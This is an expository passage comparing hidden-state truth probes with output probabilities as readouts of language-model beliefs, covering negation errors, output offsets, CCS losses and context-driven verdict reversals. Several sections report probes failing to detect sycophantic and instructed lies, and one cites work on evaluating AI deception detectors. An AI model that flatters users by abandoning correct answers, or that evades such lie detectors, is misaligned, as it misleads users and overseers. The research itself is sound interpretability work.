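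A model, like the probe that scored true statements at 0.9 and false ones at 0.6, can rank a statement above its negation and still accept both, because both margins can be above zero. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case in which LLaMA-2-70B answered "true" both when asked if an albatross is an organism and when asked if it is not.

The margins of Qwen3-0.6B centre on a P(True) of about 0.95, so the probabilities of a valid conclusion and its opposite add up to roughly 1.9. This is a negation error of about 0.9, and the model labels both conclusions true. The offset from 0.5 explains why every pair was contradictory. Moving the cut-off removes many of these contradictions but not all. At 81% accuracy, the error rates for valid and invalid conclusions add up to 38%, so up to 38% of pairs can still get the same label for both conclusions. If the errors within a pair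 are independent, the figure is 2 × 0.81 × 0.19, or 31%. Removing the remaining contradictions would require a better ranking of valid conclusions above invalid ones.

An offset can also make answers change with the wording. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing of the question, the words allowed as answers and the order of the options in five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was no better than guessing, however well the model could rank the conclusions. The ranking changed far less. For Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the margin's AUROC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across all 18 combinations. Rewording had mainly moved the scores past a fixed cut-off, which someone who saw only the answers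 might mistake for a change in the model's beliefs.

However, the correction needs information that a person asking a single question doesn't have. Villuri and colleagues tried to estimate the offset without labelled examples by giving the 0.6B model content-free placeholders, a method that other researchers had used successfully. Accuracy reached only 55.9%, because the estimate depended heavily on the placeholder. A cut-off fitted to one phrasing also didn't always work for another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% where the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. So the probabilities may contain information that someone who has only the answer can't recover.

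An offset doesn't explain every failure. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, in effect asking the 0.6B model whether the conclusion did not follow, accuracy fell to 38%. With an offset alone, the model would have answered YES every time and scored 50%. It answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were about invalid conclusions, for which YES was now correct. These counts fit a balanced sample of 200 questions. If so, the model said both that the conclusion followed and that it didn't in 160 cases, and in 32 of the other 40 it gave opposite answers to the two versions of the question, both wrong. It seems to have ranked the conclusions as if the question hadn't been negated. If it did, a more central cut-off would make accuracy worse.

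Arbitrary labels caused a similar reversal. When "B" stood for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one ordering of the options. The ranking was almost perfect but backwards, so the model had evidently reversed the letters' meanings. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, which is a reason for caution with any P(True) calculated from letters.

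Larger models' answers also lean one way. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked each of five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts. One version of each question asked whether the model agreed with a description of the text, and another asked whether it disagreed. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of them. Llama-3.3-70B said "yes" 1,289 times when asked if it agreed and 3,125 times when asked if it disagreed, so it must have said "yes" to both versions of at least 1,020 questions.

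Braun describes the models as biased towards "no" because they rejected more descriptions when asked a yes–no question than when choosing between two named options. But Braun's combined counts for the agreeing and disagreeing versions lean towards "yes" in four of the five models and nearly balance in GPT-4o. Counts of answers can't show whether the underlying ranking was good, so these contradictions are compatible with an offset but don't establish one.

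A fixed bias toward "yes" or "no" doesn't explain every contradiction in recent models either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "must", with reasoning turned off or set low where possible. Twenty of the models scored below 50% either on the questions whose answer was "yes" or on those whose answer was "no". Qwen3-0.6B again fits a fixed bias toward "yes", as it accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones.

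An offset in the output probabilities probably doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.7's answers to negated questions. In plain questions, the model accepted 89% of valid inferences and only 13% of invalid ones. In negated questions, averaged over several wordings, it said "yes" for 24% of the valid inferences and 25% of the invalid ones. An offset can hide a good ranking when it makes nearly all the answers "yes" or nearly all "no". These answers were mixed, but the mix was almost the same for valid and invalid inferences, so a single change of cut-off would be unlikely to separate the two.

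### Plausible conclusions and the maze

The comparison between probe and margin also depends on what the probe detects. In the logic task, a probe could do well by detecting conclusions that sound wrong, without using the premises. Villuri and colleagues checked this by fitting a probe to hidden states from prompts with the premises removed. It reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. The AUROC was 0.828 when the premises came from a different problem. Much of the probe's success therefore came from the conclusion itself.

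The effect varied with the kind of false conclusion. When false conclusions swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, the probe without premises scored only 0.592, while the full probe scored 0.915. The full probe must therefore have used the relation between premises and conclusion. On false conclusions made by negation, the probe without premises scored 0.933. Negation leaves traces that make a sentence easy to classify, so a probe can separate conclusions from their negations without assessing whether they follow from the premises. In a consistency test, a probe that rejects a negated sentence may thus be responding to the sentence's form.

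To rule out such cues, Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which an ant moves around a grid. The prompt lists moves, such as three units left and two units up, and then proposes a final position. Each false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the position had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level.

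The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to guessing. A probe fitted to 1,600 examples therefore doesn't automatically find hidden knowledge. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

Villuri and colleagues present the shorter paths as a small version of the logic result, but the shorter paths give less support to the view that outputs hold almost the same information. The probe's lead was 0.118, larger than in the logic task, and the margin was only slightly better than guessing, so a new cut-off could not have recovered most of what the probe found. On this task, which best excludes surface cues, a good part of the information in the small model's hidden states didn't reach its output. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the margin reached 0.799 and a fitted cut-off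 raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%, so an offset again accounted for much of the failure.

### Stronger baselines for the output

The logic and maze tasks are synthetic, and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Tests on other tasks show that a probe's advantage depends partly on what researchers compare it with.

Surface cues can also explain a probe's success when a model writes its own answers. In a separate experiment, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions and two other models grade them. For the 4B model under strict grading, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so a reader could often see the error from the text. The hidden states may still have been informative, but a probe's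 score in such a setting is poor evidence of concealed knowledge unless researchers also test how well the text predicts correctness.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to other information for predicting errors. They trained a classifier to predict a model's errors from the prompt, the response, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples, then added a score from a hidden-state probe. They used two cybersecurity tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

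In the open-ended task, the models had to name the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and the hidden states raised the AUROC by at most 0.004 in the main comparison. This small gain is weak evidence, because the classifier had already reached 0.97 to 0.99 without hidden states, and for Qwen the identifier alone gave 0.983. The classifier had more room to improve on the multiple-choice questions, where hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama. When Li, Ma and Wang also let the classifier see Llama's full explanation, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The weaker baseline had therefore inflated the gain, but the remaining gain was several times larger than the 0.008 that Villuri and colleagues found at a similar model size.

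Two other comparisons leave the size of the remaining gap uncertain. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict when a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. A hidden-state probe scored 0.033 higher in AUROC than a fitted measure of output uncertainty, but with only 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, which is compatible with either no advantage or a large one. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. Most of what those probes detected was therefore already in the output, but output readouts could not recover the rest, and the size of that remainder depended on the model's architecture and training.

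Factual recall is also harder to explain by an offset than the logic task. In the logic task, the prompt supplied the premises and the model only had to judge what followed from them. When a model has to retrieve a fact from memory, its output may lack information. The average gap of 40% in hidden factual knowledge is a gap in ranking, which no cut-off can close.

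## The view that neither method reads a single stable belief

The arguments for probes and for output probabilities both assume that the model has one belief about each statement, which probes and answers measure with varying accuracy. On a third view, researchers first have to show that this single belief exists. If a model forms a new assessment in each context, or keeps several that only partly overlap, a probe and an answer can disagree without either being a faulty measurement. The more consistent of the two then need not be closer to what the model believes.

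*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a practical definition of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. Attributing a belief that changes with every prompt helps little with prediction. The paper describes language models' beliefs as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals.

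### Four standards for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out the conditions a representation inside a model must meet before it is useful to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human belief don't work on models. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, but a model can't collect the dollar. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in its hidden states.

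Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and if they don't, there is little reason to talk about beliefs. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth correlates with being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe could be detecting any of the three.

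Coherence covers the negation and paraphrase tests. It also requires the reading to work on combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". It can be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so a coherent reading should accept one and reject the other. Coherence alone is too weak because features such as "most Westerners believe this" can satisfy it nearly as well as truth does. It also allows readings that are consistent but wrong.

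Uniformity requires the same way of decoding truth to work across subjects. A direction that pointed towards truth for cities and towards falsehood for numbers would fail, even if a separate probe for each subject worked perfectly. This standard matters most in practice, because people want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know, where they can't fit a new probe. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better tools could change what counts as uniform. If the representation of truth moved predictably to later layers as sentences became more complex, a method that followed it would still be uniform.

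The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces text. This excludes information that a probe can find but that doesn't affect the output. Researchers can test for use by altering the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as it would if the belief had changed. For example, if they change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are". The test is harder to apply to truth than to grammar. The effect of a false belief depends on the task, since even a model that is deceiving someone does better with true beliefs.

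All four standards are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect a model to meet them perfectly. People's beliefs aren't fully coherent either, and it is still useful to talk about them. A model that only partly meets the standards may therefore still have beliefs, and a few contradictions don't show that it has none. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation.

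### How a preceding sentence moves the verdict

Schouten and colleagues tested how much a verdict depends on the text before it. Their experiment is one of the few to score probes and output probabilities for self-consistency on the same material. They used EntailmentBank, which has school science questions and facts that support the right answer, and SNLI, which has descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. A typical SNLI item pairs the premise "Four children are playing in some water" with the hypothesis "The children are wet".

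The model read each hypothesis in five versions: without a premise, after a premise that the prompt called correct, after the same premise called incorrect, after random letters in place of the premise, and after an unrelated premise. Call the resulting scores for the hypothesis p₀, p₊, p₋, p_random and p_unrelated. The premise effect is PE = p₊ − p₀, and there are four errors:

E1 = |(p_random − p₀) / PE|

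E2 = |(p_unrelated − p₀) / PE|

E3 = (p₋ − p₀) / PE, or 0 if this is negative

E4 = |(p₋ − p₊) / PE|

An E1 of 1 means that random letters moved the verdict as much as the relevant premise did. E3 and E4 correspond to two defensible ways of treating a premise that the prompt labels incorrect. E3 is zero if the model accepts the label and stops counting the premise as support. E4 is zero if the model ignores the label and relies on its own view of the premise. No readout can score zero on both. For example, if the score is 0.5 without the premise, 0.9 with it and 0.6 with its negation, E3 is 0.25 and E4 is 0.75.

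None of these errors depends on the right answer, and none measures negation error, which the scoring formula rules out. The output readout is P(True), calculated from the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect". The table gives the results for two Llama 2 models, with each probe at its most accurate layer. Some probes were trained on text without premises and others on text with affirmed premises.

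| | Readout | Layer | Accuracy | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | Output | – | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| | Logistic regression, no premises | 16 | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| | Difference of means, no premises | 19 | 89% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| | Logistic regression, with premises | 18 | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| | Difference of means, with premises | 14 | 89% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
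| 7B, pictures | Output | – | 69% | 1.18 | 1.41 | 0.72 | 1.49 |
| | Logistic regression, no premises | 15 | 84% | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| | Difference of means, no premises | 14 | 80% | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| | Logistic regression, with premises | 21 | 94% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| | Difference of means, with premises | 19 | 92% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 13B, science | Output | – | 88% | 1.38 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
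| | Logistic regression, no premises | 17 | 93% | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| | Difference of means, no premises | 20 | 94% | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| | Logistic regression, with premises | 17 | 98% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means, with premises | 17 | 93% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| 13B, pictures | Output | – | 87% | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| | Logistic regression, no premises | 23 | 93% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
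| | Difference of means, no premises | 14 | 75% | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| | Logistic regression, with premises | 17 | 98% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | Difference of means, with premises | 18 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

These probes were more accurate than the output in all but one comparison, but they weren't reliably steadier. Some of the probes trained without premises had lower E1 and E2 than the output, and others had higher. On the science questions in the 13B model, irrelevant text affected the output less than it affected either of these probes. The probes trained with premises had lower E1 and E2 than the output in every case, but their training text had the same format as the test, an advantage the output didn't have.

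Even that advantage is measured relative to how strongly each readout responds to relevant premises. On the 7B science questions, a supporting premise raised the average output score from 0.50 to 0.61, and raised the score of the logistic regression probe trained with premises from 0.50 to 0.92. Multiplying those effects by E1 suggests that random letters moved the output score by roughly 0.1 and the probe score by roughly 0.2, so the probe's score wasn't more stable, even though the probe was better at distinguishing relevant text.

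Choosing a layer for its low errors can also select an inaccurate probe. For logistic regression without premises in the 13B model, moving from layer 17 to layer 9 cut E1 on the science questions from 1.80 to 1.04, but accuracy fell from 93% to 63%. Schouten and colleagues also fitted a probe without truth labels, by making the hidden states of a statement and its negation mirror each other. On the pictures, this probe's accuracy was 12% at the layer of the 13B model where its overall errors were lowest. It was fairly self-consistent but usually wrong, as one would expect from Herrmann and Levinstein's objection to coherence as a sole standard.

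In E3 and E4, the same kind of probe treats a negated premise in two different ways. With logistic regression and premises in the 7B model, the score for a supported science answer was 0.92 after an affirmed premise and 0.60 after a negated one, not far above the 0.50 it had with no premise. For pictures, the scores were 0.90 and 0.81, against 0.51 with no premise. A premise saying that "Four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description still counted as strong support for "The children are wet". The model can't see the picture, so it has no independent belief about the scene. The probe may be responding to the shared subject matter.

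Schouten and colleagues found no layer that stores the model's own assessment before the context affects it. At every layer where a probe was more accurate than chance, it was also sensitive to premises, even if it had learned from text without any. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the vector separating true from false statements in a LLaMA model was 27% to 89% longer, depending on the dataset, when only the true statements or only the false ones had context. Some of that increase may reflect the context itself, since the two groups then differ in more than truth. Either way, a probe's scores for the same statement on its own and in a conversation may not be comparable.

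The results are better on whether the model uses the truth direction. Schouten and colleagues shifted the hidden states of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of the 13B model. The probe's scores then fell for hypotheses that followed from those premises, by about ten percentage points at most, and rose for hypotheses that the premises contradicted. The model therefore seems to use the truth direction when it draws inferences, although the test measured the effect on a later probe score, not on the model's answer.

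### Verdicts that invert during a conversation

Irrelevant premises are a mild form of context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested the effect of whole conversations, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes–no questions, attached each answer in turn, and fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the answer token. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's. The resulting margin is negative when the probe ranks the false answer higher.

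Their first probe failed when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe's margins turned negative. It may have been tracking the appropriate answer, which is usually also the true one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, and the resulting probe gave the same verdicts even when the instruction reversed the model's answers.

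They then had the model read two existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one it discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the power of chakras (spiritual energy centres) and ends up calling itself a god. The margins for generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but the margins for questions about the conversation's subject turned negative. This happened in every layer from about a third of the way through the model onward, so reading a different layer would not have avoided it. A conversation the model wrote itself had a similar effect.

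The model's answers changed in much the same way. This is how often they were correct:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe was more consistent than the answers on opposite day, but only after Lampinen and colleagues had trained it on opposite-day prompts. In the two long conversations, which weren't in the probe's training data, both the probe and the answers stayed consistent on general facts but reversed on the subject under discussion. A probe trained without labels, using the method of Burns and colleagues, did worse. It usually scored below chance on questions about the conversation, and in long conversations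 it was unreliable even on generic questions.

A change of verdict can be consistent if the context provides relevant new information. Under the usual rule, conditionalisation, the probability of each statement after learning E should equal its earlier probability given E. A relevant premise can therefore justify a change. The reversal in the chakras conversation fails this standard because the conversation contains no evidence about chakras, only earlier claims that appear to come from the model.

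A second possibility is that the conversation changes what the question is about. If the model is playing a character, "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) may be about that character, just as a question about Frodo is about a novel. Two of the experiments fit this reading. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margins swung back and forth depending on which side the model was on. Changing evidence could hardly explain those swings. When the model had only written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margins barely moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

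If that reading is right, the probe's verdicts at the start and end of a conversation are about different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But that wouldn't show that the probe reads one stable belief. Someone using the probe sees two opposite scores for the same sentence and can't tell from the scores which question each one is about. Verdicts that had all reversed would still pass a negation test, so consistency within one context is no evidence of stability across contexts.

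Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and chose extreme ones. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4B version, so it may be a by-product of models' ability to adapt to context, which tends to grow with their size.

### General and specific truth directions

Uniformity fails if truth has a different direction in each subject, and earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how far truth directions transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that these results can all be right, because hidden states contain both general and specific truth directions.

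The researchers collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but it failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first kind, sycophantic lies, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user claiming expertise preferred another answer. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as the lie. A probe trained on this second kind usually scored ordinary false statements above true ones, with an AUROC of 0.28.

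A single probe trained on all the data did well on every set. Failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that there is no shared direction, since a probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of shared and subject-specific directions. To separate them, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the data, removed its direction from the hidden states, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the type of statement. After they removed the general directions, probes fitted to single subjects still classified their own subject well but were close to chance on the others.

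This makes it harder to say which direction is the belief. Two probes that mix the directions differently could agree on nearly every sentence about cities and disagree on other subjects. The general direction better meets the standard of uniformity, but the specific ones seem to better meet the standard of use. Ying and colleagues added each kind of direction to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be just a combination of specific ones, one that a probe can find but the model doesn't use.

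The effects are small, a 5% to 7% change in the relative probability of the two answers. The test used only factual questions, but the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, which may be why it did harm. The conflict between uniformity and use is a plausible reading of one experiment, and other models may not show it.

Training on human preferences seems to affect how far the directions overlap. Probes trained on factual and other ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70B model and 0.62 in the version tuned for chat. Du and colleagues found that tuning left the truth direction for simple statements largely unchanged. The two results are compatible if tuning mainly changed how the model represents the sycophantic cases. But calling those cases lies assumes that the model's first answer was its belief. A model that changes its answer in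 response to someone with a doctorate in the subject may be deferring to an expert, and a truth probe would then be right not to detect a lie.

### Confidence signals that come apart

If several readouts measure one belief, they should broadly rise and fall together. *Not One Belief* tests this with short factual questions. The model answers, the user sends a follow-up message, and the model answers again. Four signals estimate the model's confidence in its current answer: the confidence it states, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, P(True), and a linear probe that learned to recognise correct first answers and then stayed fixed. These are the average changes after each kind of message for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions:

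| The user | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that the four signals can't all estimate a single underlying confidence. The averages alone don't establish this, because each signal could be the same belief plus its own offset. For example, stated confidence might drop by a tenth whenever a conversation continues.

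AUROC is a better test because such offsets don't affect it. Before the user objected with a wrong answer, the probe, the likelihood and P(True) each had an AUROC of about 0.85 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Afterwards the probe fell to 0.65 and the likelihood to 0.63, while P(True) stayed at 0.86 and stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73. In this case the objection made the probe less accurate but not P(True), which is an output readout, and the case for probes predicts the opposite.

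The probe seems to have followed whether the model kept its answer. When asked to answer again, the model kept 81 of its wrong answers. The probe's score for these rose by 0.38 on average, while P(True) rose by only 0.01. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, as it would if the probe tracked truth, but tracking truth would not explain the rise for the wrong answers it kept.

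This holds for fewer models than it first appeared to. When the probe was tested on its training questions, its score rose on persistent errors in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On held-out questions, the rise was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, but the change was close to zero for Qwen2-7B and negative for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-14B, the score rose or fell depending on whether the user asked again or agreed. The study was also exploratory, as neither of its original hypotheses held up. The evidence that the signals diverge is stronger than the evidence about what the probe measures instead of truth.

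### Predicting many answers from one number

Work on outputs best supports the reply that belief comes in degrees. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects imperfectly. They test whether one number per case is enough to predict how the model responds to many different prompts.

They used 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, for instance whether to accept a bet at given odds. If z is the degree of belief, the probability of choosing "yes" on decision prompt j is

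P(yes) = σ(α_j + β_j · ln(z / (1 − z)))

where α_j is an offset for that prompt and β_j, which must be positive, is how strongly the answer depends on the belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Giving each case a second number did not detectably improve them. In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the full set of answers. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions depended on how the prompt framed the choice. They often needed more confidence to act when it was presented as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

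This is good evidence that recent models' answers are more consistent than experiments on models from 2022 to 2024 suggest. It doesn't show that they pass a negation test. Because each prompt has its own offset, a model's answers could fit the formula well and still accept two incompatible claims. The prompts also supplied the evidence for each case, so z may reflect a consistent reading of a patient's record rather than a belief the model already had. Smolin and Wilder tested no probes, and nobody knows whether a truth probe would recover the same number.

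In the last experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case several times and gave repeated probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The belief therefore depended partly on the model and partly on the text it had just written. Comparing a probe on a bare statement with an answer that follows a page of reasoning may mean comparing two different beliefs.

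One number may also leave out part of a belief. Two people who have seen ten and a thousand coin tosses may both put the chance of heads at 0.64, but the next ten tosses should change the first person's estimate much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests for this difference in nine open-weight models and finds that they hold an answer without the weight of evidence behind it, which they work out again from the text each time. In one comparison, a rate stated in the prompt carried very different weight under two questions with the same correct answer. It counted as much as 54 observations under one question, while no amount of evidence moved it under the other. A probe and an answer could therefore agree on every statement without showing how either would change when the model reads something new.

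## Does consistency count as evidence when the probe was trained for it?

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to be consistent. If the probe passes a negation test, the result may reflect the probe's training rather than the model. How much the result still counts as evidence depends on the loss, the formula that combines two scores into one, and what else in a text could satisfy the same consistency requirement.

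### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

CCS turns a yes–no question into a contrast pair by attaching each answer to it. For "Are cats mammals?", the text x+ ends in "Yes" and the text x− ends in "No". The model processes the two texts separately, and CCS keeps the hidden state at the last token of each. CCS then trains the probe on these pairs of hidden states, without labels for which text is true.

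One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so their hidden states differ in a way that has nothing to do with truth. A probe that detected the last word would give the two texts in every pair opposite scores. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, no linear probe can put every "Yes" text above the cut-off and every "No" text below it. Because w·h now averages zero over each group, b would have to be positive for the "Yes" texts and negative for the "No" texts.

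Training then searches for the w and b that minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

[1 − p(x+) − p(x−)]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The bracketed consistency term is the square of the negation error. It is not enough on its own, because a probe that gives every text 0.5 satisfies it perfectly. The confidence term, min(p(x+), p(x−))², penalizes this because it is small only when at least one of the two scores is close to zero. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The confidence term is not enough on its own either, since a probe could minimize it by giving every text zero, but the consistency term then adds a penalty of 1.

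CCS can't determine which end of its scale means "true" because its loss is the same whether a statement and its negation score 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. A probe that gives every text the same score has its lowest loss, 0.20, when that score is 0.4. Any probe with a loss above 0.20 therefore does worse on the loss it was trained to minimize than a probe that ignores the text.

### The averaged score is consistent by arithmetic

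After training, p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may differ, so Burns and colleagues average them:

s(x) = ½[p(x+) + 1 − p(x−)]

For the opposite answer, the two texts swap places:

s(not x) = ½[p(x−) + 1 − p(x+)]

Adding the two lines cancels every p and leaves 1. The averaged score therefore has zero negation error whether the probe is well trained, untrained or buggy. The two verdicts are also opposite unless both scores are 0.5.

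Nothing in the formula is specific to probes. It works on any two numbers between 0 and 1, including the P(True) values of a model that says "yes" to nearly everything:

| | p(x+) | p(x−) | Negation error before averaging | s(x) | s(not x) | Negation error after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained probe | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0 |
| P(True) of a model biased towards "yes" | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |
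| Two random numbers | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0 |

Comparing averaged probe scores with unaveraged answers would therefore favour the probe, no matter how little it had learned. A fair comparison would average both readouts or neither.

Averaging can legitimately be used to keep a threshold offset from affecting the verdict. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that s(x) exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·(h+ − h−) is positive, where h+ and h− are the two hidden states. The constant b and everything the two states have in common cancel. But the verdict only ranks the two texts, and doesn't show whether the probe would accept either of them alone.

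This also means that the separate scores need not behave like probabilities. On BoolQ, Fry and colleagues fitted one CCS probe to the encoder of the model UnifiedQA and another to its decoder. The decoder probe's scores clustered around 0.5, yet its verdicts were 97.8% accurate. The encoder probe's scores were much more confident, but its verdicts were only 52.3% accurate. Fry and colleagues suggest that researchers stop reading CCS scores as probabilities.

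A CCS probe can still fail a negation test when its two scores are checked separately, and it often does. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, repeated the experiment with UnifiedQA and tested the probe on questions outside its training set. The probe often scored the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question as both true or both false. Its loss on these questions was sometimes above 0.20, the loss it would get by scoring every statement 0.4. Most of the averaged verdicts were still right, because the probe usually scored the correct version higher than the wrong one.

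Burns and colleagues published a histogram in which nearly all the averaged scores were close to 0 or 1, but it came from the training questions. On new questions, Roger found an additional bump around 0.5, which is the average when both members of a pair get similar scores. Burns replied that the distinction between training and test questions matters little for a method without labels, because one can always train on the questions one wants answered. That is a fair defence of the accuracy figures, but it doesn't help with consistency, since training on a pair directly pushes its scores to sum to one.

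### Any yes–no feature can reach the minimum loss

A probe that is consistent on new pairs might still track something other than truth. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to have the required structure, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes–no feature of the questions has it.

To prove this, let h(q) be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. Set p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q). The scores in each pair sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of the two scores is zero, so the confidence term is also zero. The averaged score is then h(q).

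Three questions are enough to show how little this rules out. Suppose the questions are whether cats are mammals, whether 22 + 59 = 237 and whether Paris is in France. There are eight ways to answer them, and each has a loss of zero:

| Cats | Sum | Paris | A feature that gives these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The statement is true; or it contains no digits |
| No | Yes | No | The statement is false; or it contains digits |
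| Yes | No | No | It mentions an animal |
| No | Yes | Yes | It mentions no animal |
| No | No | Yes | It mentions a city |
| Yes | Yes | No | It mentions no city |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None: the answer is always "yes" |
| No | No | No | None: the answer is always "no" |

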